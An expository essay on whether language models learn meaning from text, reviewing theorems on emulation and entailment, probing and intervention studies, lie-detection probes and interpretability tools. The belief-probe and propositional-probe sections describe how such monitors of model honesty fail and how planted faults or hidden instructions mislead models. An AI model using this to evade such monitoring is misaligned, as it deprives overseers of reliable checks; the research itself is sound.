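The first is denotation in a context. The context κ of an expression e is the text to its left and right, and ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value e has in that context. In simple arithmetic, "2+6" has the value 8 when "+4" follows it. In a Python program, "x" has the value 2 after the line "x = 2" and may have another value elsewhere.

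The second is the assertion oracle, an imaginary source that answers questions about whether two expressions have the same value in a context:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The oracle never reveals what the value is.

The third is emulation, which takes two programs. The emulator, μ, receives an expression, can query the oracle any number of times, and must eventually stop and output a representation of the expression. The comparer, δ, cannot query the oracle. It receives a context and the representations of two expressions, and must decide whether the expressions have the same value in that context. A class of languages is emulatable if a single pair of these programs gives the right answer for every language in the class, every context, and any two expressions that can occur in that context.

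The emulator's output corresponds to a language model's internal representation of an expression, and the oracle corresponds to the training text. The oracle gives the learner more information than real text would, since no real corpus shows, for every pair of expressions, whether they are equal.

### When every expression has one value

Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Their first theorem is that a learner can emulate all such languages, and they prove it by giving a procedure for doing so.

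To represent an expression, the emulator goes through every possible string in a fixed order, shorter strings first, and uses the oracle to check whether each has the same value as the expression. It outputs the position of the first one that does. The search always ends because the expression itself is one of the strings. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value, so the comparer only has to check whether two positions are equal. Its answer is right in every context because the values don't change from one context to another.

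Suppose the language consists of sums, and the list begins with the digits from 0 to 9, in positions 0 to 9. The emulator stops at "4" for both "2+2" and "3+1", so it represents both as 4. It represents "2+3" as 5. These results match ordinary arithmetic only because of the order of the list. If the list had started at 9 and run down to 0, the emulator would have represented "2+2" and "3+1" as 5 and still met the definition. The emulator identifies which expressions share a value, but nothing connects that value to four coconuts.

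A consistent swap of values would leave every answer from the oracle unchanged, as with the swapped referents of "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome", so even under the positive theorem, a text-only learner doesn't learn what expressions refer to. Merrill and colleagues grant that if meaning is a link to objects in the world, an ungrounded system lacks it in a direct sense. They asked whether such a system could at least reproduce the relations between meanings.

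### The hidden limit

Their second theorem is that some languages cannot be emulated. The proof uses a family of languages made up of tiny Python programs. Each program defines a function, leq(), that checks whether a number n is smaller than M, then prints either the function's result or the word "True". The program specifies n, which varies from one program to the next. M has the same value, m, throughout a language, but no program specifies it. Each language in the family has a different m, which may be any natural number or infinite.

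To emulate these languages, a learner has to represent "leq()" and "True" well enough to tell, for any n, whether they have the same value. They do whenever n is smaller than m. Suppose the learner asks the oracle about every n from 0 to 100, and the answer is yes each time.

| Number in the program | If the limit is 101 | If there is no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any n from 0 to 100 | Same value | Same value |
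| 101 | Different values | Same value |

The learner now stops and writes down her representations, which are the same in both cases because she has had the same answers. Then the comparer gets a program in which n is 101. The values differ if the limit is 101, because 101 is not smaller than itself, but they are the same if there is no limit. The comparer has the same information in both cases and so gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

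A learner that tested up to a million could not rule out a limit of 1,000,001. The same argument applies to any emulator. When run on the language with no limit, it must stop after finitely many queries to produce a representation. Let N be the largest number it queries. In the language whose limit is N + 1, the emulator gets the same answers and produces the same representations, so the comparer gives the same answer about N + 1 in both languages. One of those answers is wrong. No emulator can therefore handle the whole family, although anyone who knew m could work out every program at once. Merrill and colleagues liken m to a cryptographic key.

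### Would it help to see?

The proof relies on the learner's evidence being finite, not on its being text. Imagine a machine with a tray and a lamp that lights whenever the number of coins in the tray is below some hidden limit. A learner with good eyesight tries every number of coins up to 100, and the lamp lights every time. She still can't tell a limit of 101 from no limit. She could open the machine and find out how it works, but a text-only learner could likewise come across a sentence that states the limit. The programs in the proof contain no such sentence. The theorem therefore gives little support to the idea that perception is what a text-only learner lacks.

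Saul Kripke made a similar point about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. She says that 68 plus 57 is 125, but nothing in those answers shows that she didn't mean quus by "plus" all along, in which case she should now say 5.

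Kripke's sceptic goes further than the theorem. In the theorem, the hidden limit has a definite value that the learner cannot discover. The sceptic holds that no fact about the speaker's behaviour or mind makes it true that she meant plus, which is closer to Quine's view of translation.

Most people are nevertheless confident that they mean plus. If they are right, it can't be because of the finite list of sums they have done. One explanation is that people prefer simpler rules and expect others to prefer them too. A text-only learner could have the same preference and guess, after a hundred successes, that there is no limit. Under the theorem, this guess is not enough, because an emulator also has to be right in the language where the limit is 101.

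It also requires the learner to make no errors. Merrill and colleagues point out that people who know a language do make them, and suggest studying a looser version of their definition. Loosening it makes a large difference. If no program contains a number above a million, the learner can find out all she needs to know about the limit with about twenty questions, by asking about the middle number and halving the range each time. If the numbers have no maximum but always come at random from the same source, then after a hundred successes she can guess that there is no limit. The chance that the first hundred numbers fall below the limit and the next one doesn't is at most 1 in 101, because the next one would have to be the largest of the 101.

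Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, recall a precedent. In 1967, E. Mark Gold showed that a learner who sees only grammatical sentences is not guaranteed, in general, to find the correct grammar. Researchers avoided this problem by asking learners to estimate how probable each sentence is, which they can do approximately, and language models come from that tradition.

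Another difficulty with real text is that its authors disagree. Someone who rejects both "The Earth is flat" and "Zero equals one" treats them as equally false. If the learner is told only that at least one author does this, she can't tell whether every author rejects a flat Earth or somebody believes in it. Merrill and colleagues prove that even infinitely many assertions pooled in this way would leave such questions open. But a real corpus also shows how often people write each sentence, which is information the oracle didn't provide.

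### Getting entailment from frequencies

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the reverse. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) argue that a learner could discover entailments from text, because people's beliefs affect which sentences they write one after another.

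Their simplest model is a speaker who picks sentences at random from those she believes. Write p(xy) for the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. For speakers of this kind, x entails y if and only if

p(xy) = p(xx)

Suppose a third of the speakers believe that John has no cat, a third that he has one and a third that he has two. The only sentences are "John has no cat", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats", and "a cat" means at least one. Speakers who believe he has two cats can truthfully say either of the last two sentences, and they choose each half the time. The text "John has two cats. John has two cats." therefore has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, which is 1/12. "John has two cats. John has a cat." has the same probability, so "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat".

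In the other direction, "John has a cat. John has a cat." can also come from speakers who believe John has exactly one cat and have nothing else to say. Its probability is 1/12 + 1/3, or 5/12. "John has a cat. John has two cats." has a probability of only 1/12, so "John has a cat" does not entail "John has two cats." A learner could do this calculation without knowing what a cat is.

Nobody talks like this, of course. A better model is what the paper calls a Gricean speaker, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to be informative without saying too much. The more a text tells the listener, and the less effort it takes to produce, the more likely such a speaker is to choose it. She would rarely say "I have two cats. I have a cat", because the second sentence adds nothing. If $ marks the end of a text, the condition for entailment becomes

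p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The left side compares how likely a speaker who has said x is to add y with how likely they are to stop. The right side makes the same comparison for a speaker who has said y and might repeat it. If x entails y, then y is redundant in both cases and the two ratios are equal. The 2022 paper claimed that equal ratios also guarantee entailment. According to an erratum mentioned in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also have equal ratios. Equal ratios are therefore good evidence of entailment but don't prove it.

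The 2022 paper also has a more general theorem, which matters more for the text-only learner. It covers any relation between the meanings of two sentences, such as entailment. The probabilities of texts determine such a relation if and only if any two interpretations of the language that disagree about it would lead speakers to produce at least one text with a different probability. Text can therefore reveal whatever affects what people write. The theorem doesn't show how to find the relation, or even whether a computer could.

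Entailment probably meets this condition, but reference often won't. On Putnam's Twin Earth, the rivers hold a different liquid from ours. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets could have written the same sentences about their rivers equally often. A learner with either planet's library could discover from these frequencies that "It is raining heavily" entails "It is raining", but not which liquid was falling.

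A learner that relied on counting would need an enormous amount of text to learn even entailment. Merrill and colleagues estimate that the test needs about 10¹⁰ sentences when each sentence has four words, which is roughly what the language model GPT-3 was trained on, and about 10¹⁷ when each has ten. A language model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, but training does little to make its estimate of p(yy) accurate, because people so rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. But in a small artificial language with three possible situations and seven basic utterances, a simple model that predicted each word from the previous two separated entailments from other pairs better than chance and better than counting.

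Bhar, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2023) prove that large language models cannot learn entailment and consistency as formal semantics defines them, focusing on words such as "every". This needn't contradict the 2022 result, which assumes a model that assigns every text its exact probability and leaves open whether any real model could learn these probabilities.

### The test on real models

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues tried the Gricean test on language models including GPT-2 and several versions of Meta's Llama. They used existing collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailments or not, along with some artificial pairs that isolated particular constructions. For each pair they took the logarithms of the four probabilities and computed

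score = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

According to the theory, entailments should score about zero and other pairs should score higher. On the general collections, the score separated the two groups better than chance, but entailments scored higher than the other pairs. The reversed test worked better on models that predicted text better, and it improved as a model was trained further. Sentences built around "and" and "or" mostly followed the theory, while passives and sentences with "all" and "some" followed the reversed pattern.

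The most likely problem was the assumption that people avoid saying what already follows. To check it, the researchers searched reviews, news, books and Wikipedia for sentences that the previous five sentences entailed. The rate was lowest in Wikipedia, at 0.24 per cent, and highest in one collection of news articles, at 1.88 per cent. They estimated that Gricean speakers would produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000 sentences. About 44 per cent of the examples were repetitions. One reviewer, complaining of a lemon in a glass of beer, added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions, such as a Wikipedia passage that ruled out all but one possible classification of a fossil animal and then stated the remaining one.

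People may repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. Merrill and colleagues devised a version of the test that would cancel this effect, but it still worked only in reverse. They think explanations are a more promising answer. A conclusion is easier to take in after the reasons for it, so a writer may state it even though it already follows from them. If the reasons help enough, entailed sentences become more likely than others, as the experiment found. The researchers present this as a first attempt, and it doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. They also allow that some of the models' probability estimates may be wrong.

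The experiment is good evidence that predicting text makes a model's probabilities sensitive to entailment. It is weaker evidence for the theory of how this happens, since the theory predicted the opposite pattern. The researchers could tell which pattern indicated entailment only because people had labelled the pairs, and a text-only learner has no labels. A model might still use the pattern without being told its direction, but to find out whether the model represents entailment, researchers would have to examine its internal states as well as its probabilities.

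### What a single remark leaves out

Cheng and Cotterell return to Bender and Koller's idea of meaning as what a speaker intends, and they put a number on how much of it the words carry. Someone on a building site who shouts "Slab!" wants a colleague to bring a slab, and the word alone doesn't say so. Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context, which covers everything except the utterance. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains once a listener has the utterance is H(M | U), and it has two parts:

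H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even in context, which is usually small because people mostly understand each other. The second is the uncertainty that the context would remove.

The main theorem limits how often anyone can recover the meaning from the utterance alone. If p is the probability of guessing right and there are |M| possible meanings, then

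p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log(|M| − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun, so that a question like "Have chewing gum?" might be about you, me or her. If the three are equally likely, H(M | U) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the only value of p that satisfies the inequality is one third. The listener can do no better than pick one of the three at random.

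The bound holds for any way of representing the utterance, including the activations of a perfect model trained on unlimited text. Cheng and Cotterell tested it on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which omitted the pronoun. They calculated a ceiling of about 93 per cent for recovering the right pronoun from a line. Simply reading off the pronoun, or guessing "I" if there was none, scored 85 per cent. The activations of six language models, three of them also trained on images, did not score much higher. In a second test, people described one of three colour chips to a partner with messages such as "Darkish red", and the models again stayed below the calculated ceiling for recovering the colour.

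The theorem is sound, but it is about interpreting an utterance, while the paper's title describes a limit on learning a language. A native Mandarin speaker who read one of these subtitles on a card, without seeing the programme, would face the same limit, and nobody would conclude that she hadn't learned Mandarin. Context in this model also includes the earlier conversation, much of which is text that a language model normally has. Cheng and Cotterell suggest studying richer contexts next. Their result does show that training can't restore information that a remark never contained, so a chatbot that has only a user's typed question may miss what anyone in the room would see.

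### How much of meaning is relations?

In all the positive results, the text-only learner learns relations, such as which expressions share a value or which sentences follow from others. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that meaning arises from how a system's internal states relate to one another, so for them these relations are a large part of what there is to learn. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) makes a point close to Harnad's about the dictionary, but allows that a model without senses can partly infer what a word stands for from the words around it.

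The same paper reports that people born blind learn what animals look like from language, and that their knowledge agrees with sighted people's on most dimensions but diverges on colour. Language evidently carries a lot of information about things the learner has never seen. But the comparison with a text-only learner is only partial, because a blind person has touched a dog, heard it bark, and learned the word "dog" from people talking to her, while a text-only learner has had no contact with any animal.

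*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models as circumventing the grounding problem without solving it, because they rely on connections that people have already made between words and the world. On this view, a model can write sensibly about coconuts because people who had handled coconuts wrote about them first. Many people who have never been to Paris also rely on others in this way when they use the word "Paris", so such reliance doesn't by itself show that a speaker fails to refer.

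## What do a language model's internal states track, and how can one tell?

A model that learns to predict what people write about coconuts may come to keep track of coconuts too. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look inside it. Finding an activation that rises whenever the model reads about rain isn't enough to show that the activation stands for rain. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three tests for whether an activation represents something.

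The state must carry information about rain, so that someone who knew only the state could guess better than chance whether it is raining in the text. The rest of the system must use this information, so that changing the state changes the output the way a change in the weather should. The state must also be able to be wrong. For example, it could occur when the text describes a dry day, and the model would then continue as though it were raining.

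A car's fuel gauge carries information about the tank, but the engine doesn't use it, so bending the needle doesn't change how far the car will go. Error has to be possible too, because otherwise a state would stand for whatever triggered it, and a model that mistook a sprinkler for rain would count as correctly representing "rain or sprinklers". Deciding whether the state is supposed to track rain or "rain or sprinklers" requires a theory of what makes a state about something, which laboratory methods don't supply.

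### Probes and interventions

The usual test for information is a probe. A researcher labels some sentences "rain" or "dry", runs them through the model and records the activation vector h at a chosen layer. She then trains a small classifier on most of the vectors and their labels. The simplest kind gives each label c a score

score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's weights w_c and constants b_c, and leaves the language model alone. Finally, the researcher tries the probe on sentences that played no part in its training.

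A probe may succeed by learning the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed this in 2019 by training probes to predict arbitrary labels for words. The more flexible probes learned many of these labels, so their high scores on real grammatical categories were weaker evidence about the model than they seemed. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, therefore count any readout that the examiner supplies as part of the measuring instrument. To credit the agent with the interpretation, the examiner needs evidence from the agent's own mechanisms.

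An intervention can provide such evidence. The researcher changes h until the probe's output switches from "rain" to "dry", runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the model now writes what it would write about a dry day.

### The network that learned Othello

In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues applied both methods to a small network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs, and a single move can change the colours of many discs.

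The network received only sequences of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", without the rules or a picture of the board. After training on about 20 million randomly generated games, it chose an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because another network, trained without the games that began with one particular move (about a quarter of all possible games), did almost as well on those games.

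The researchers then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, like the one in the formula above, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent on a network with random weights.

For the intervention, the researchers stopped the network partway through a game and chose one square, such as one with a white disc. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified that square as black, then let the later layers run. They compared the moves the network favoured with the legal moves on the edited board. The two sets differed by 2.68 moves on average before the edit and by 0.12 after it. The method worked even on boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, where the average difference fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

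This result bears on all three tests. The activations carry information about the board, the network uses that information to choose moves, and after an edit the network chooses moves that suit a board other than the one in the actual game.

Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found out why the linear probes had done badly. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player who is about to move, not whether it is black or white. When they trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", the probes were almost always right, and adding one vector to the activations was enough to switch a disc from one player to the other. The first team had looked for its own categories and almost missed simpler ones that fitted the network better. Quine's linguist faced the same danger when he assumed that the natives divide the world into rabbits.

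In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard repeated the exercise with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. Keyon Vafa and colleagues were more skeptical in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), where they trained networks further on new tasks to see what the networks would carry over. Othello networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, which suggests that they keep only as much information about the board as they need for the next move. Another network predicted the orbits of planets very well, but when Vafa and colleagues trained it to estimate the forces on the planets, its estimates implied a law of gravity that made no sense.

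These findings are compatible with the editing experiments, because a network can have states that stand for the discs, and use those states to choose moves, without having one general-purpose model of the game.

### Colour, place and time

Othello is a closed world with a few rules, and the researchers always knew the state of the board. The early studies of ordinary language models tested whether a model trained only on text encoded things that people perceive.

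In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether text-only models such as BERT capture how colours relate to one another. They took a standard set of 330 colour chips that English speakers had named and plotted them in CIELAB, a colour space where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. They compared these distances with the distances between the models' activations for the colour words. The two sets of distances matched significantly better than chance, and warm colours matched better than cool ones. So text preserves some of the structure of colour, as the studies of blind people's knowledge also suggest, but not all of it.

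Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022) whether a model could connect this structure to something outside language. They gave GPT-3 the names and red, green and blue values of a few dozen colours, then asked it to name new colours. They did the same with directions such as "left" and "north" on a small grid. The largest model could often extend the pattern to words missing from the examples. It could also do this when the researchers rotated the whole space, which preserves the relations between the concepts, but not when they assigned the words at random. This suggests that a model that already has the relations needs only a few examples to connect them to the world. Such examples might rule out a swap like the one that made "Paris" refer to Rome.

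Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether language models track place and time in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of tens of thousands of places through Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For places around the world, the probes on the largest model explained about 91 per cent of the variation in position, but they did much worse within New York City. Other probes estimated when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when news headlines were published.

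The maps drawn from these probes mostly pass only the information test. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan had already estimated the positions of American cities from how often their names occurred near the same words in newspapers. Texts about cities near each other mention the same rivers and roads, so any system that records which words occur together will also record some geography. A probe alone can't show whether a model uses the coordinates when it works out, say, which of two cities is further north.

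### Keeping track of a situation

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas studied whether models track what has just happened in a story, rather than fixed facts such as where Paris is. One task involved seven beakers of coloured liquid and instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Probes of the model's activations could often identify a beaker's final contents, even when the text never stated them. The researchers then took activations from a text in which one beaker was empty and inserted them while the model processed a text in which a different beaker was empty. The model tended to continue as though both were empty, so it was using these internal states to produce text.

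A later example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model far larger than the ones that learned about beakers. When researchers at Anthropic asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this as the best available kind of evidence, because a wrong explanation would probably have failed the test. They add the reservation that the feature belonged to a second network, which the researchers had trained to imitate Claude in a more readable form, although the changed answer came from Claude itself.

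A model can also keep track of things in an unexpected way. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Zifan Carl Guo and Andreas trained models to work out the final order of some objects after a series of swaps. A person would probably update the order after each swap. The models instead combined neighbouring swaps into larger rearrangements, layer by layer. Some first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. An observer who looked for a running record of the objects' order would not find one, even though the models' answers were correct.

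Few studies have tracked how a model comes to link a word to a situation. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), Shuyu Wu, Ziqiao Ma and colleagues trained models on transcripts of adults talking to children, along with descriptions of what was happening around them. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for a horse in the scene and another for the word "horse" in speech, so the model couldn't rely on the spelling. As training went on, the model became more likely to predict the spoken word "horse" when there was a horse in the scene, by more than word co-occurrence could explain. The link depended mainly on attention in the middle layers, which gathered information from the scene and passed it to the point where the model predicted the word. The same thing happened with images and in another modern type of network, but not in an older type that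 compresses everything it has read into one running summary. Because the "scene" in the basic experiment was also made of tokens, the study explains how a network connects two streams of input, but not how either stream comes to be about horses.

### Who is bound to what

After a model reads "Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist," a list of its active concepts wouldn't show whether it was tracking who has which job.

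In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt extract propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from a language model's activations. They first use ordinary probes to pick out the activations for names, countries, occupations and foods. They then work out which items go together, such as which occupation goes with which name. Earlier work had shown that models mark things that belong together with similar vectors. The researchers found the part of the activation space that holds these marks and paired the items whose marks matched best.

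The probes, developed on simple template sentences, still worked when a language model rewrote the sentences as short stories or translated them into Spanish. A hidden instruction in the prompt, a deliberately planted fault or a gender stereotype could lead the probed model to give wrong answers, such as the wrong job for a person. In these cases, the propositions the probes read from its activations were more faithful to the text than its answers were.

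This is the closest anyone has come to an entry in Chalmers's thought log, but it covers only a few relations that the researchers chose in advance. It records what the model takes the text to describe and doesn't show whether the model believes it. The researchers also supplied the rule that pairs names with jobs. Quigley and Maynard show why that matters with an agent in a simple grid world. The agent interpreted each word of a command accurately, and combining its interpretations by the proper rule would have produced the right action for a new command. The agent failed because it did not combine them that way.

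### Facts that work in only one direction

The states discussed so far are activations, which last only while the model processes a text. The model's lasting knowledge is stored in its weights. Chalmers compares this distinction to the one between judging something now and believing it even while asleep.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find and change single facts in a model's weights. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the vectors for "Space Needle" so that it no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring certain middle-layer activations at the last token of the name brought the answer back. They then altered the weights of one middle layer to change the model's answer for a given name. After they edited the model to place the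 Eiffel Tower in Rome, it mentioned Rome in reply to differently worded prompts.

Someone who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also expect a list of Rome's sights to include it. In *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (2023), Jun-Yu Ma and colleagues tested whether language models edited to change a fact could also recall the new fact in reverse. The models usually gave the new answer when asked in the direction of the edit, but did very badly in the reverse direction. Peter Hase and colleagues found in the same year that the layer where the tracing method located a fact poorly predicted which layer was best to edit. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that researchers have found where the belief is, or that there is a single belief to find.

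Ordinary training has a similar weakness. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but could name the celebrity, given the parent, only 33 per cent. When the fact was in the prompt, models could use it in both directions. This suggests that the weights often store something closer to a one-way association between names than to a belief about two people. It doesn't prove that the model represents nothing, since people also find some facts easier to recall in one direction than the other.

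### Probes for belief

Other researchers have looked in a model's activations for a sign of whether a sentence is true. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on the activations for true and false sentences, and it classified sentences on new topics with 71 to 83 per cent accuracy. Collin Burns and colleagues had earlier searched without using sentences labelled true or false. They looked for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, as a consistent believer's would.

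Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both approaches in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Probes that worked well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" often failed on the same sentences with "not" added. A probe that tracked truth should have worked on both, so these probes were probably tracking something that correlates with truth in plain affirmative sentences, such as how familiar the statement is.

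Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues found a different problem with the unlabelled method. When their prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the method often picked out Alice's opinion instead of the correct answer. Alice's opinions are consistent too, so requiring consistency doesn't distinguish them from the model's own. This is a reproducible form of the problem of acceptance that Friedman and Duede raised.

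Some of these failures can be fixed. In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues found that activations separate true from false sentences along two directions, one of which reverses when a sentence is negated. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences can ignore the reversing direction, and theirs classified about 94 per cent of simple statements correctly. But people supplied the labels it was trained on, and it would fail wherever the model's representation of what is true differed from their judgement.

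### What single neurons do

A probe can only find what its designer thought to look for. An observer might do better to start with the network's existing parts, most obviously its neurons. A neuron in a transformer responds to certain patterns by adding a fixed vector to the running total that the layers pass along. Most researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

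The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which express each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They hoped each entry would represent a single concept.

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread this evidence. He attributes the confusing neurons in the old image model mainly to faults in its design and to weak research tools. Ordinary improvements to the design made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in language models have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. A technical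 companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

A neuron can be easier to interpret when one looks at what it adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that makes "John" more likely both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks incoherent if judged only by what activates it. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons have something to do with the fact.

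They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the concepts that an internal vector encodes, to read what a neuron adds. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer version that better detects the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Researchers can also test such a reading by intervening on the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used the vectors of single neurons to change models' behaviour, and this worked about as well as methods that need training. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

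There is already a dispute about how far readable neurons make a model's predictions readable. In the companion paper, keeping only the most active neurons in one model, about 7.8 per cent of those in the parts tested, raised its prediction error by just 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron can be read on its own, the account of a single prediction may therefore be too long for anyone to read.

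### Turning activations into sentences

Several groups have trained language models to read activations and report what they find in ordinary English. An activation oracle, for example, takes in an activation and answers questions about it. To train one, researchers need activations whose contents they already know. They might take a conversation in which the user asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics, hide that request from the oracle, and train it to answer questions about the conversation from an activation alone.

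An oracle can also guess from the question. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible answer whatever the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10 per cent either way. When the subject was a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

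Their own tool, the natural language autoencoder or NLA, needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation where it would normally receive the vector for a word, and writes a few short passages of description. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction, and it adjusts the reconstructor to come closer. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

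FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This measure does not require the description to be readable or true. In early attempts, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their scores went up. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbaliser for straying far from the style of those summaries. This keeps the descriptions in good English, but the way they describe a model's thoughts comes partly from what Claude imagined.

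Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that the description is correct. A library's shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without describing its contents. The verbaliser and reconstructor could share a code of this kind even if each description read like fluent English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstruction scores fell only slightly, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, and a secret code is unlikely. These tests don't show whether the descriptions are true.

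Some of the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any one claim was true. All these comparisons concern claims that can be checked against the text. No comparable record exists for checking claims about what the model expects or suspects.

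### Does the description come from the state?

Interventions can test these descriptions too. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the NLA's description of its activation at the line break mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, adjusted other words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. In about half of the attempts, the line ended in "mouse" or "house".

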